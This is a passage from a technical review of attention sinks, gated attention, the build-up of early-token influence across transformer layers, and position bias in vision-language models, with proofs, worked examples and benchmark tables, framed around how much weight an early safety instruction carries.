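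Ran-Milo also shows that ReLU attention solves the task perfectly with no attention on BOS. ReLU attention sets negative scores to zero and doesn't force the weights to add up to 1, so a head can output nothing. Gu and colleagues saw the same thing in ordinary language models. At 1 billion parameters, replacing softmax with a sigmoid whose weights don't have to add up to 1 reduced the share of heads with a sink from 45% to 2.5%, and the loss rose only from 3.07 to 3.10.

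### Can the sink carry information about the prompt?

Some researchers think that a sink does more than absorb surplus attention. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, describe two rival views of the sink, either as a null position for attention heads that have nothing to retrieve or as a staging area where the model stores information to retrieve later. They write that both views predict the same measurements.

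The staging-area view seems wrong for the first token, because the causal mask stops that token from attending to later ones, so it has no information about the prompt to store. In Qwen's vision-language models, the first token's vector began to carry such information only when Zhu and colleagues lifted the mask for that token. The view is more plausible for later sinks, such as background patches in an image, because they can draw on everything before them.

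A token with no information about the prompt can still be important to the computation. Xiao et al., cited by Rizwan and colleagues, coined the term "attention sink". They ran models that kept only the most recent tokens in memory, and the models broke down as soon as the first few tokens dropped out. Keeping four of those early tokens in memory fixed the problem. Yet Gupta and colleagues blocked attention to the first token in two vision-language models and saw no harm on their fruit task. Other sinks, such as image patches or turn markers, may have taken over, but nobody has shown this.

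### Models that need less of a sink

If sinks exist because heads can't output nothing, then a head that *can* output nothing should not need one. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, gave heads this ability with a gate:

$$Y' = Y \odot \sigma(X W_\theta)$$

Here *Y* is the head's ordinary output, *X* is the vector of the token that is attending, and $W_\theta$ is a learned matrix. The sigmoid function σ produces numbers between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the output by them entry by entry. Softmax is unchanged, so the attention weights still add up to 1. But if a head's output has a size of 2 and the gate is at 0.05, only 0.1 gets through, whichever tokens the head attended to.

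The researchers, most of them from Alibaba's Qwen team, compared versions of a text-only model with 15 billion parameters, of which about 2.5 billion are active for any one token. They measured the average attention to the first token and the average size of the largest activations:

| Version | Attention to first token | Largest activations |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 46.7% | 1,053 |
| Separate gate for each head | 4.8% | 94 |
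| One gate shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 |
| Gate on the values instead of the output | 29.7% | 125 |
| Gate that ignores the input | 36.4% | 471 |
| Gate that never closes below one half | 45.1% | 892 |

The last row supports the explanation particularly well, because a gate that can't close doesn't let a head output nothing, and the sink stays almost as large as before. The gate on the values removed most of the massive activations but left much of the sink, which shows that the two don't always occur together. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) similarly reports that gates that respond to the current token suppress sinks, while static gates do not. In *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026), gating also weakened the sink in Pythia-410M, a smaller text-only model.

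Rizwan and colleagues could not reproduce the effect in models of about one million parameters. In those models, changing the training objective removed almost all of the sink, even though the architecture stayed the same. Models this small are poor evidence about large ones, but the result suggests that softmax alone is not enough to produce a sink, and that the sink also depends on what the model learns to do.

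Removing the sink freed about 42% of the attention for other tokens, but this barely improved how well the model used its input within the text lengths used in training. On RULER, a test of finding and combining facts in long texts, the gated model scored 79.8 at 32,000 tokens and the ordinary one 79.5. The gap became large only when Qiu and colleagues extended both models to 128,000 tokens, where the gated model scored 58.8 and the ordinary one 31.7.

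Some current models already use such gates. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), Qwen3.5 has them in the quarter of its layers that use full softmax attention. Its other layers have no attention weights, as *TokenGate* (2026) points out, so they can't have a sink in this sense. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next also has one attention layer in every four, according to *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026).

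Kimi (2026) announced Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters that takes text, images and video. Its model card lists 69 linear-attention layers and 24 gated-attention layers. Rizwan and colleagues note that K3's developers have published benchmark scores but no measurements of its attention sinks, so it is unknown whether the gates work as well in K3 as in Qiu and colleagues' model.

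Attention maps from gated models need extra care to interpret because the gate acts after the attention weights. A safety instruction could receive a large weight in a head whose gate is almost closed and contribute almost nothing through that head.

### What this means for an instruction after the BOS token

A safety instruction at the start of a prompt normally comes after a BOS token or a turn marker, and it doesn't receive the attention that token gets. The sink depends on that one token's massive activations and the direction of its key, while the next token has an ordinary vector and an ordinary key. In GPT-2, giving the first token the position code of the second removed nearly all the attention it received. If BOS takes 70% of a head's attention, the instruction, the image and the question share the remaining 30%.

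Deleting the BOS token wouldn't help. A model always trained with one may stop working properly without it, as Barbero and colleagues' small models did. In a model trained without one, the first word of the instruction could become the sink. That word would receive a lot of attention, but if it behaved like the first token in Llama-3-8B, its value vector would be small, so little of its meaning would reach the answer.

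If Barbero and colleagues are right, a sink also dampens the effect of every token after it, including those in the safety instruction. Any extra influence an instruction gains from being placed early must then come from something other than the sink, such as the many later tokens that can attend to the instruction and pass its information on from layer to layer.

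## Why do early tokens gain influence as layers stack up?

Early tokens gain influence because later tokens absorb part of their content and pass it on in every further layer. A token that attends to a word in the middle of the prompt also receives what that word has gathered from the start. This happens even when every head spreads its attention evenly, so it doesn't require an attention sink. In text-only models, residual connections and positional encodings counteract this effect, and tokens at both ends of the prompt often have more influence than those in the middle. There is much less evidence for vision-language models.

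### Four tokens with equal attention

Suppose a prompt has four tokens, and each divides its attention equally among itself and the tokens before it. For simplicity, we ignore the residual connection and assume each layer replaces a token's vector with the average of the vectors it attends to. After one layer, each of the four original vectors has a 0.25 share in the fourth token's vector.

In the second layer, the fourth token again averages four vectors, but three of these are now mixtures. The first is still pure token 1, the second is half token 1, the third is one third token 1 and the fourth is one quarter. Token 1's share is therefore

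$$\frac{1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{4}}{4} = 0.521.$$

Token 4's own content appears only in the fourth vector, so its share falls to 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.063. A third layer repeats the process:

| Layers | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.521 | 0.271 | 0.146 | 0.063 |
| 3 | 0.720 | 0.200 | 0.064 | 0.016 |

The fourth token gives each token 0.25 of its attention in every layer, yet after three layers nearly three quarters of its content comes from token 1. An attention map would show the equal weights but not token 1's larger share of the content.

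For longer prompts and uneven attention, the calculation is a product of matrices. If $A^{(t)}$ is the table of attention weights in layer *t*, the share of token *j* in token *i* after *T* layers is

$$P_{ij} = \left(A^{(T)} \cdots A^{(1)}\right)_{ij}.$$

This sums over every path from *j* to *i* that takes one step per layer. With two layers, there are four paths from token 1 to token 4, one through each of tokens 1 to 4, but only one path from token 4 to itself.

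The same calculation for the 625-token prompt with the street photograph, still with equal attention and no residual connection, gives these shares in the last token of the question:

| Part | Tokens | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 5 layers | 32 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOS token | 1 | 0.2% | 1.1% | 4.1% | 19.9% | 100% |
| System prompt | 40 | 6.4% | 23.2% | 44.5% | 65.7% | 0% |
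| Image | 576 | 92.2% | 75.6% | 51.4% | 14.3% | 0% |
| Question | 8 | 1.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

(The zeros are rounded.) Over the first few layers, the system prompt gains far more influence than the BOS token, which is what a developer would want for a safety instruction. But the BOS token then takes over the system prompt's share, and after 32 layers, the depth of LLaVA-1.5-7B's language model, it has essentially all the influence. A real model that behaved like this could not answer the question, so the calculation must leave out something important.

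### A proof for attention without residual connections

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that this collapse doesn't depend on equal attention. Their model has one attention head per layer, no residual connections and no small networks that process each token separately. They also assume a fixed limit on the size of the query and key matrices in every layer, and on the size of the product of the value matrices. Under these assumptions the attention scores stay within a fixed range, so softmax gives every token the mask allows at least some minimum weight ε.

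The share of token *j* in any later token then satisfies

$$P_{ij}^{(t)} \le C\,\bigl(1 - (j-1)\,\varepsilon\bigr)^{t} \quad \text{for } j > 1,$$

where *C* is a constant below 1 and *t* is the number of layers after the first. As *t* grows, the right-hand side goes to zero for every token except the first, whose share must therefore go to 1.

The proof relies on the mask working in one direction. Each token at position *j* or later gives at least ε of its attention to each of the *j* − 1 tokens before *j*. Those earlier tokens contain nothing from position *j* onwards, because the mask stops them from attending to it. So every layer replaces some of the content from position *j* onwards with earlier content, and no layer can reverse this. In the four-token example ε is 0.25, so token 4 keeps at most a quarter of its share in each layer, which gives the values 0.25, 0.063 and 0.016 in the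 table.

The theorem predicts the direction of the drift much better than its speed. In a 625-token prompt, ε can be at most 1/625, so after 32 layers the bound still allows token 2 a share of about 0.95. Uneven attention could make the drift far slower than the tables show.

Wu and colleagues proved similar results for two other masks. A sliding-window mask lets each token attend only to the most recent *w* tokens, including itself, so early content needs several layers to reach distant tokens. With a window of 157 tokens, the last of 625 tokens can't depend on the first until the fourth layer. A narrower window slows the shift of influence toward early tokens, but the influence still eventually concentrates entirely on the first token.

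With a prefix mask, the first *K* tokens can all attend to one another, and only the tokens after them follow the causal rule. As layers are added, influence concentrates in the prefix as a whole, and each prefix token keeps a share above some fixed minimum. Gu and colleagues found attention sinks in the same places, on the first token under a sliding window and on all the prefix tokens under a prefix mask.

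### Positional encodings pull the other way

Many positional encodings lower the match between tokens that are far apart, which favours recent tokens within each layer. Wu and colleagues analysed this first for a decay mask, the method used in a type of encoding called ALiBi, which subtracts *m* times the distance from each attention score. In a single layer, the weight on a token *x* positions back then shrinks roughly as $e^{-mx}$. Over many layers, however, distant tokens have more paths to the current token, and its dependence on them is proportional to

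$$\binom{t+x}{x}\, e^{-mx}.$$

The first factor counts the paths and grows with distance, while the second shrinks. Their product peaks at a distance of about $t/(e^m - 1)$. With *m* = 0.1 and 32 layers, the most influential token is about 295 positions back, and doubling the depth increases that distance to about 600. With 32 layers and *m* = 0.8, the value in the researchers' experiments, the most influential token is only 25 positions back. If the peak lies beyond the start of the prompt, the first token has the most influence.

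They found the same trade-off for rotary encoding, but with a much weaker bias toward recent tokens. Their main result assumes the model uses only the slowest of the encoding's rotations, at about 1/10,000 of a radian per token. The weight then falls as $e^{-c(x/10{,}000)^2}$, where *x* is the distance in tokens and *c* is an unspecified constant. If *c* is 1, a distance of 600 tokens reduces the weight by only 0.4%. Heads that use faster rotations would have a stronger bias toward recent tokens.

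This helps explain how a model can attend most to recent tokens and still depend heavily on early ones. Zhang and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 is biased toward later image patches, but that bias concerns direct attention, so early tokens could still accumulate influence across layers.

Wu and colleagues tested the theory on small attention-only networks that they trained from scratch. Each input had eight labeled items followed by a query, and the network had to give the label of the item in the query's class. During training, the matching item was equally likely to be in any position, so the training data favored no position. In the test, they put the same item in two positions with different labels and compared the network's accuracy when the earlier label was correct with its accuracy when the later one was.

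Deeper networks were more strongly biased toward the earlier position, with or without a positional encoding. The decay mask and rotary encoding both reduced this bias, the decay mask more so. The networks were tiny, but the results are direct evidence that the architecture can produce a bias that isn't in the data.

Training data also affects which positions a model favours. In another experiment, the correct item was always either first or last. Two-layer networks with a causal mask and no positional encoding learned to favour only the first position, while those with positional encoding learned to favour both ends and did worst in the middle. This U-shape did not appear when the training data favoured only one position or none. Part of the U-shape in large models could therefore come from texts that put important information at the beginning and end, although nobody has measured how much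 natural language text does this.

### Why real models don't collapse onto the first token

The explanation must also include the residual connection, which carries some of a token's own content from layer to layer. Lee describes the same effect in graph neural networks.

To see what this changes, suppose that each of the four tokens keeps half of its old vector in every layer and takes the other half from attention, which it still spreads equally. The fourth token's shares are now:

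| Layers | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 0.255 | 0.193 | 0.161 | 0.391 |
| 3 | 0.379 | 0.220 | 0.156 | 0.244 |

After two or three layers, the tokens at both ends have more influence than those in the middle, but this U-shape doesn't last. Token 4 keeps only 62.5% of its share in each layer, so after ten layers it has less than 1%, and all the influence eventually shifts back to the first token. A residual connection of constant strength only delays this shift.

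Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, therefore let its strength vary from layer to layer. They describe one layer as

$$R^{(t)} = (1-\lambda_t)\, I + \lambda_t A^{(t)},$$

where *I* leaves every token unchanged and $\lambda_t$, between 0 and 1, is the weight of attention in layer *t*. Setting every $\lambda_t$ to 1 gives the model of Wu and colleagues, and setting it to 0.5 gives the table above.

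They proved that, under similar assumptions about the size of the matrices, the outcome depends on the sum of all the $\lambda_t$. If the sum grows without limit as layers are added, only the first token's content remains in the limit. If the sum stays finite, every token keeps some of its own content. For example, a constant λ of 0.5 leads to collapse, but the sequence 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on adds up to about 1.64 and doesn't, so collapse is not inevitable. We can't use the theorem to determine whether an existing model would avoid collapse, because it concerns infinitely many layers and existing models have a finite number, such as 32 or 80.

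The results for a limited number of layers are more useful in practice. They require that a later token never puts a larger share of its attention on the tokens before a given point than an earlier token does. This was almost exactly true of the averaged attention weights in the models the researchers tested. Under that condition, each extra layer can only shift the last token's dependence toward the start. A stronger residual connection or a positional encoding that favours recent tokens shifts it toward the end.

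These opposing forces often produce a U-shape, but they don't guarantee one. Herasimchyk and colleagues give a three-token example that satisfies the conditions and still puts about 84% of the influence on the middle token. Finding out whether a model has a U-shaped profile therefore requires measuring it.

They measured it in ten text-only models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. To find the strength of attention in each layer, they compared the sizes of the vectors before and after it:

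$$\lambda_t = \frac{\|X^{(t)}\| + \|\mathrm{Attn}\| - \|X^{(t-1)}\|}{2\,\|X^{(t)}\|}$$

$X^{(t-1)}$ is the vectors before attention, Attn is what attention adds, and $X^{(t)}$ is their sum. If the three have sizes of 10, 2 and 11, λ is 3/22, or about 0.14, far below the 0.5 in the example. The researchers used these strengths to predict how much each position should influence the next word. They compared the prediction with the actual influence, measured as the change in the predicted word's probability when an input token's vector changes slightly. They averaged this over 1,000 texts of 256 tokens for each model.

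The measured profiles were broad and often U-shaped. To score a prediction, the researchers calculated how far, on average, they would have to move its influence along the text to match the measurement. Over 30 combinations of model and dataset, the average distance was 62% of the text's length for predictions based on attention alone, 60% for those using a constant λ of 0.5, and 9% for those using the measured strengths (about 23 tokens in a 256-token text). The measured strengths also gave the best prediction in texts of 2,048 tokens, and when the researchers erased each token's vector instead of changing it slightly.

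The results are most convincing for the five ALiBi models, because the prediction for these used only the mask, the positional encoding and the measured strengths, with no information about which words attend to which. The prediction for Falcon-RW-7B was off by only 3% of the text's length. For the five models with rotary encoding, the prediction also used each model's own average attention pattern, so a close match is less surprising. Most vision-language models in this report use rotary encoding.

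Herasimchyk and colleagues also predicted how changing the strength of attention would affect influence in six models, then tested their predictions. When they multiplied the output of every attention layer in BLOOM-7B1 by 0.8, the first 26 positions lost 0.74 percentage points of the total influence. When they multiplied it by 1.2, those positions gained 0.78 points. The theory had predicted a loss of 1.21 and a gain of 1.41. Across the six models, it predicted the direction correctly in all 24 comparisons, although four of the changes were too small to distinguish from zero. This is better evidence for the mechanism than a matching curve, because they made the predictions before seeing the results.

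The theory leaves out the small networks that process each token separately, and it uses attention strengths from trained models without explaining how training produces them. The texts were ordinary prose, not prompts with instructions, so the high influence of early tokens doesn't show that the model would obey a rule placed at the start.

### Earlier work on positions stored in the vectors

Before these theories, *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) found that the causal mask also adds information about each token's position to that token's vector. The researchers gave Mistral-7B, a text-only model, a list of 50 keys with values and asked for the value of one key. The model attended more to the correct pair when it was near the start or end of the list than in the middle.

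The researchers then changed the mask in layers 2 to 8 so that the right pair could not attend to anything before it, as if it came first. In the unchanged layers 15 to 20, the model now attended to the pair more strongly wherever it was, and almost as much in the middle of the list as at the start. Giving the pair the position numbers of the first pair did not have this effect, and it made matters worse when the pair was near the end.

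This shows that the mask in early layers affects attention in later ones. But the change also kept content from the other pairs out of this pair's vectors, which could have made the pair easier to find for reasons unrelated to position.

Yu and colleagues addressed that problem in a second experiment. They averaged the vectors of 2,000 random strings and looked for entries whose values rose or fell steadily from the first token to the last. They found such entries, which they called positional hidden states, in every model they examined, including models without a positional encoding. In Mistral-7B, subtracting a fixed number from entry 213 of one pair's vectors greatly increased the attention that pair received.

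They used this to reduce the bias by rescaling a single entry when the last token computes its attention. In Vicuna-7B, enlarging the entry shifted attention toward the start of the prompt, and reversing its sign shifted it toward the end. On a longer list of 140 pairs, rescaling raised Gemma-1.1-7B's average accuracy from 82.3% to 97.5% but lowered Llama-2-13B's from 71.0% to 53.9%. These models are old, and Yu and colleagues point out that newer ones such as Qwen2.5 already do almost perfectly on such tasks. The work is still useful early evidence that position bias doesn't come from the positional encoding alone.

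### Images whose tokens attend in both directions

The proofs above apply to the order of tokens under a mask, whether the tokens represent words or image patches, but some vision-language models change the mask for images. According to *From Drop-off to Recovery* (2026), PaliGemma, an open model from Google, lets all input tokens attend to one another, including those in the system prompt, the image and the task text. That study of image segmentation (marking which pixels belong to an object) lets only image tokens attend to one another in both directions, as do Kim and colleagues in their variant of LLaVA.

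PaliGemma uses a prefix mask, with the whole prompt as the prefix. Wu and colleagues proved that in a model with this kind of mask and no residual connections, every prefix token keeps a share of the influence at any depth. The real PaliGemma may therefore have little or no bias toward the start of its prompt, but this is only an inference, because the model has residual connections and its training could create a bias.

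With two-way attention among image tokens only, the drift toward the start continues, because the image can still draw on the system prompt and the system prompt can't draw on the image. Repeating the equal-attention calculation for the street photograph shows how much slower it becomes. These are the combined shares of the BOS token and system prompt:

| Mask | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 32 layers |
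|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal throughout | 7% | 24% | 49% | 100% |
| Two-way within the image | 7% | 13% | 19% | 89% |
| Two-way within the whole prompt | 7% | 7% | 7% | 7% |

If real models behave similarly, a safety instruction before the image gains less from its early position when image tokens can attend in both directions. If the image comes first, its tokens form the prefix, and under the theorem the image as a whole has more influence than all the text that follows. Nobody has tested either prediction on safety instructions.

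The best experimental evidence concerns prompts with several images. *Identifying and Mitigating Position Bias of Multi-image Vision-Language Models* (2025) changed the attention mask so that images either could not attend to one another or could do so in both directions. Both changes made accuracy more even across image positions. This would be expected if early tokens gain influence through accumulation, because under either mask the second image can no longer pass on content from the first unless the first can also pass on content from the second. The study concludes that one-way attention between images is the main source of the bias. The results fit that conclusion but don't show how the influence travels through the layers.

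Other experiments show that the causal mask affects performance, but not that early tokens gain influence. *Rethinking Causal Mask Attention for Vision-Language Inference* (2025) reports that letting image tokens attend to later tokens improved performance, even in models trained with a causal mask. This improvement could come from giving early patches more information. Letting text tokens attend to later tokens severely disrupted the models' predictions. *Beyond the Vision Encoder* (2025) tries to reduce differences in how well models handle different parts of an image, but it explicitly assumes that the causal mask causes those differences.

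### Position codes with two or three dimensions

There is even less evidence about position codes for images. The results for rotary encoding assume that each token has a single position number, so the distance between two tokens in the code matches their distance in the sequence. This is true for LLaVA-1.5, but Qwen2.5-VL uses separate numbers for time, height and width, so the two distances can differ a lot.

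When a 24 by 24 grid of patches enters the sequence row by row, the first patch of the second row comes immediately after the last patch of the first row, which is 23 columns away in the image. It comes 24 positions after the patch directly above it, which is only one row away. An encoding that favours nearby patches could therefore favour the patch above over the last patch of the first row, even though the patch above comes earlier in the sequence. Such an encoding would not meet the condition under which Herasimchyk and colleagues proved that positional encodings shift influence toward the end of the sequence, which is that the encoding favours whichever token comes later.

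The number of paths depends only on the mask and the order of the sequence, so early patches still have more paths than later ones under a two-dimensional position encoding. If that encoding also weakens the bias toward recent tokens, patches at the top of an image could accumulate more influence than they would under ordinary rotary encoding. This is an inference from the formulas, and a trained model could use the height and width numbers in ways that cancel this effect.

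Zhang and colleagues' experiment with identical numbers showed that position numbers affect direct attention to images. Testing whether influence accumulates across layers would require measuring how much each patch influences the answer, as Herasimchyk and colleagues did for words, and then comparing models that differ only in their position codes.

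## Does an earlier position change what the model answers?

Yes, position often has a large effect on the answer. Vision-language models often answer differently when researchers move one passage or image and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged. But the first position is not always the best. Models that answer from retrieved passages do best when the correct passage comes first, while in tests with several images, some models rely most on the last image and others make little use of the middle ones. Attention weights predict these effects poorly.

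### Moving one passage among ten

*Lost at the End* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses questions that need both a photograph and an encyclopedia, such as who operates the railway station in the picture. A search system retrieves passages from Wikipedia, and a vision-language model, called the reader, answers from the photograph, the question and the passages. For each question, the researchers built three prompts from the same ten passages, placing the correct one first, fifth or last and keeping the nine wrong ones in the same order. The wrong passages came from the search system's top 50 results, so they were often about similar subjects.

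They ran three readers on about 500 questions from each of two benchmarks, InfoSeek and E-VQA. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Reader | Benchmark | First | Middle | Last | First minus last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InfoSeek | 45.2 | 32.3 | 28.6 | 16.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | E-VQA | 63.2 | 38.6 | 36.8 | 26.4 |
| InternVL3-8B | InfoSeek | 40.1 | 23.8 | 22.2 | 17.9 |
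| InternVL3-8B | E-VQA | 59.1 | 36.5 | 35.9 | 23.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | InfoSeek | 51.6 | 33.9 | 35.5 | 16.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | E-VQA | 65.6 | 44.4 | 47.4 | 18.2 |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 54.4% of the InfoSeek questions correctly when the prompt contained only the correct passage. Adding nine wrong passages after the correct one lowered its accuracy by about 9 percentage points, while adding the same nine before it lowered accuracy by almost 26. These differences are calculated from unrounded values.

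The size of the E-VQA gaps depends partly on the scoring, which accepts any answer that contains the expected text. When the researchers required an exact match, the two largest gaps came within 3 points of the 16.5 in the first row.

Qwen3-VL-8B on E-VQA is the one clear exception to the overall pattern. It scored higher with the correct passage last than in the middle, by 3.0 points with ten passages and 5.2 with twenty. It still scored far higher with the correct passage first than in either of those positions.

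The gap between placing the correct passage first and placing it last was smallest for the largest version of Qwen2.5-VL, but it remained. On InfoSeek, it was 14.5 points for the 3-billion-parameter version, 16.5 for the 7-billion version and 10.5 for the 32-billion version. The 32-billion version scored 8.7 points higher than the 7-billion version when the correct passage was last, but only 2.6 points higher when it was first.

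### Is the image responsible?

The first version of *Lost at the End* claimed that images amplify the bias. The researchers had given the same three readers a text-only task, Natural Questions, and found gaps of 5.2 to 7.4 points between the first and last positions. The gaps with images were 2.2 to 4.5 times as large. But the questions and passages in Natural Questions were also different, so the comparison couldn't show which of these differences caused the larger gaps. The researchers acknowledged this at the time.

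Liu and colleagues have since withdrawn the claim. In the current version, they repeat three of their six tests with the same questions and passages but without the photograph. The gap did not shrink in any of them, so the bias doesn't depend on the image. It grew by 6.1 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on InfoSeek. The increases of 3.4 and 1.2 points in the other two tests were too small to distinguish from chance.

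Without the photograph, a question about "this building" no longer identifies the building. The reader model may then rely more on whichever passage comes first because it has less information. The larger gap without the photograph therefore doesn't show that images protect against the bias.

### Copying from the first passage

The readers' mistakes help explain the gap. When the correct passage came first, 30.1% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's wrong answers on InfoSeek contained text found in a wrong passage but not in the correct one. When the correct passage came last, the share was 56.5%. In one case, the reader was asked who operates Dresden's main station and answered with an operator of the Munich underground named in the first passage.

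The first passage was normally also the search system's top result, so the reader might have been copying from it because of its similarity to the question. To separate position from similarity, the researchers kept the correct passage last and reversed the order of the other nine. The reader then copied from the first passage, now the least similar of the nine, in 73 of 190 such errors, and from the most similar, now ninth, in only 7. Averaged over the reversed order and a random order, 42.5% of these errors came from the first passage, compared with 11.1% if they had been spread evenly across the nine. On E-VQA, the figure was 49.1%.

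The reader favoured the first passage even when it no longer came right after the image. When the researchers moved the image behind all the passages, the first position beat the last by 18.5 points, slightly more than before. Moving the image did reverse the order of the middle and last positions. The middle led by 3.6 points with the image in front, but trailed by 3.6 with the image at the end.

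This experiment also shows that "first" means first in the list of passages. The system prompt and the image usually come before the first passage. Moving the image to the end brings that passage much closer to the start of the prompt, but its advantage hardly changes. So the result doesn't show that the first few tokens of a prompt have an especially strong influence on the answer. A safety instruction in the system prompt also differs from these passages because it isn't one of ten similar texts that the model could draw its answer from.

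The influence of early tokens builds up across layers, which could explain the first passage's advantage. But this would also favour the fifth passage over the tenth, and those two positions gave similar results. A bias toward recent tokens could cancel the difference. The researchers tested only these three positions, so we can't tell whether the advantage fades gradually or disappears by the second passage. They don't settle on a mechanism, but suggest training data, positional encoding and concentrated attention as possible causes.

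They then tried to fix the problem by changing the search results, without retraining the reader:

- Choosing passages that differ more from one another raised accuracy by at most 1 point over six settings, which is no more than chance.
- Reordering the wrong passages brought no reliable improvement over the usual order.
- Moving the correct passage to the front, on 254 questions where it was already among the top ten results, raised accuracy from 47.6% to 50.8%, too small a gain to distinguish from chance. Moving it to the end lowered accuracy to 42.1%, a reliable loss.

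The last result is weak evidence against reordering, because the sample was small and many of the correct passages may already have been near the front. A second passage containing the answer also added little if the first already contained it. *Lost at the End* concludes that developers should change the reader, and suggests training it on examples that vary the correct passage's position to cover every position.

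### A U-shape in a similar task

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Who is in the Spotlight*, reported a different shape, with the best results at both ends. They gave four models three items, one of which contained the answer, and moved it between the three positions. The items were text passages, charts or pairs of an image and a text. The percentages of correct answers for first, middle and last were:

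| Model | Text | Charts | Image-text pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-V 2.6 | 53.2 / 49.6 / 50.8 | 59.1 / 55.1 / 55.9 | 50.6 / 46.0 / 46.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 41.8 / 38.1 / 38.8 | 48.6 / 47.9 / 51.1 | 38.9 / 35.4 / 39.2 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 32.0 / 29.9 / 31.0 | 22.6 / 21.0 / 20.2 | 25.0 / 22.7 / 22.0 |
| GPT-4o | 50.8 / 45.1 / 46.8 | 73.3 / 70.6 / 81.3 | 75.6 / 70.2 / 74.6 |

The middle was worst in ten of the twelve cases. In the other two, both from Llama, accuracy fell steadily from first to last.

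With text passages, however, these results are closer to *Lost at the End* than the label "U-shape" suggests. The first position beat the middle by 2.1 to 5.7 points, while the last beat it by only 0.7 to 1.7, about the variation between repeated runs. The last position had a clear advantage mainly in tasks with images. On charts, for example, GPT-4o scored 81.3% in that position.

Yao and colleagues also increased the number of charts from 3 to 20 and found that accuracy fell for charts in the middle but changed little for those at the ends. For MiniCPM-V, the difference between the best and worst positions was 4.0 points with 3 charts and 11.9 with 20 according to their table, but 1.8 and 6.0 according to their text. Some of this growth would occur even without position bias, because the best and worst of 20 noisy averages are usually further apart than the best and worst of 3.

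### Several images in a row

Results vary even more when the items are images. *Visual Haystacks* (2024) hid one relevant image among others. Gemini 1.5 Pro did best when the relevant image was near the start, and GPT-4o did worst when it was in the middle. Three open models, Qwen2-VL, Phi-3-vision and InternVL2, did best when it came last, closest to the question, in sets of five or fewer images. In *MileBench* (2024), GPT-4V had no trouble with items in the middle, while the open model Qwen-VL-Chat had some trouble.

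Prompt length can also change how position affects performance. *MMLongBench* (2025) placed the relevant item at six depths in prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. Some models did well when the item was at either end of the prompt, but in the longest prompts others did well at only one end. On one question-answering task, InternVL3-8B did better with the item at the very beginning, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B did better with it at the very end.

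The effect of position also depends on whether the images are separate. *Losing Visual Needles in Image Haystacks* (2024) asked models to read a digit hidden among other images. All the models it tested had strong position biases when the prompt contained separate images, one after another. When the researchers combined the images into a single picture, they found no consistent bias toward any position.

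These models are mostly old, and newer ones are more stable. In *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026) tested 18 models in May 2026. They put each question's answer options, passages, documents or images in six different orders and counted the questions whose answer changed at least once. Averaged over five kinds of reordering, the answer changed on 13.4% of questions for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 17% for Claude Opus 4.7, 19% for ChatGPT 5.5 and 62% for the smallest model, Qwen3.5-VL 0.8B.

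A model's answer can also change by chance when it gets the same prompt twice. Paruchuri and colleagues tested two Gemini models by repeating prompts in the same order, and found that reordering the prompts changed the answers substantially more often than repeating them did. They measured only whether answers changed, so we can't tell from their results whether the strongest current models favour the start, the end or neither.

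### Position bias before the language model

Some position bias may arise before an image reaches the language model. *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models* (Wu and Albreiki, 2025) studies CLIP and related models, which turn each image and each text into a vector so that a search system can match pictures with captions. These models don't write answers, but many vision-language models use an image encoder of this kind.

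The researchers kept one segment of a caption, replaced the rest with padding and moved the segment to different positions. Long-CLIP, a version of CLIP for long captions, found the right image in 58.1% of cases when the first of six segments stayed at the beginning and in 27.8% when they moved it to the end. The other five segments also worked best at the beginning.

Captions usually begin with the most important information, so the model could have learned this preference from its training data. To test this, Wu and Albreiki trained another copy on captions with the sentences in random order. In that copy, the same move lowered accuracy from 58.1% to 38.2%. So the order of the training captions accounts for about a third of the drop, and the rest must have other causes.

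The image test placed one of seven segments at different positions in an otherwise blank picture. For five of the seven segments, Long-CLIP did better when the segment was at the beginning or the end, and the advantage was stronger at the beginning. The centre was the most informative part of the pictures, so their usual content can't explain this bias. A causal mask can't explain it either, because attention in these image encoders runs in both directions. The bias was much weaker in an image encoder trained only to classify pictures than in one of the same design trained on image-text pairs, which suggests that the paired training creates or amplifies it.

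A mostly blank picture is unlike anything in the training data, so the effect could be much larger or smaller in ordinary photographs. This bias also concerns positions within one image, so it can't explain why a model prefers the first of ten text passages.

### Why the shapes differ

The results probably differ partly because a model relies less on the order of the items when it can easily rule out the wrong ones. *Lost at the End* used wrong passages that a good search system had ranked as close matches, and most of the late-position errors came from copying them. Yao and colleagues used only two wrong items, which in the image-text task were unrelated to the question.

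The effect of position also depends on the number of items. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on InfoSeek, the gap between the first and last positions grew from 6.9 points with three passages to 17.5 with twenty. But competition among items can't be the whole explanation, because *Visual Haystacks* and *MMLongBench* show that position can affect models differently even on the same task with the same number of items. Differences in training data are a plausible cause, but only the Long-CLIP experiment tested this directly, and it used a model that doesn't write answers.

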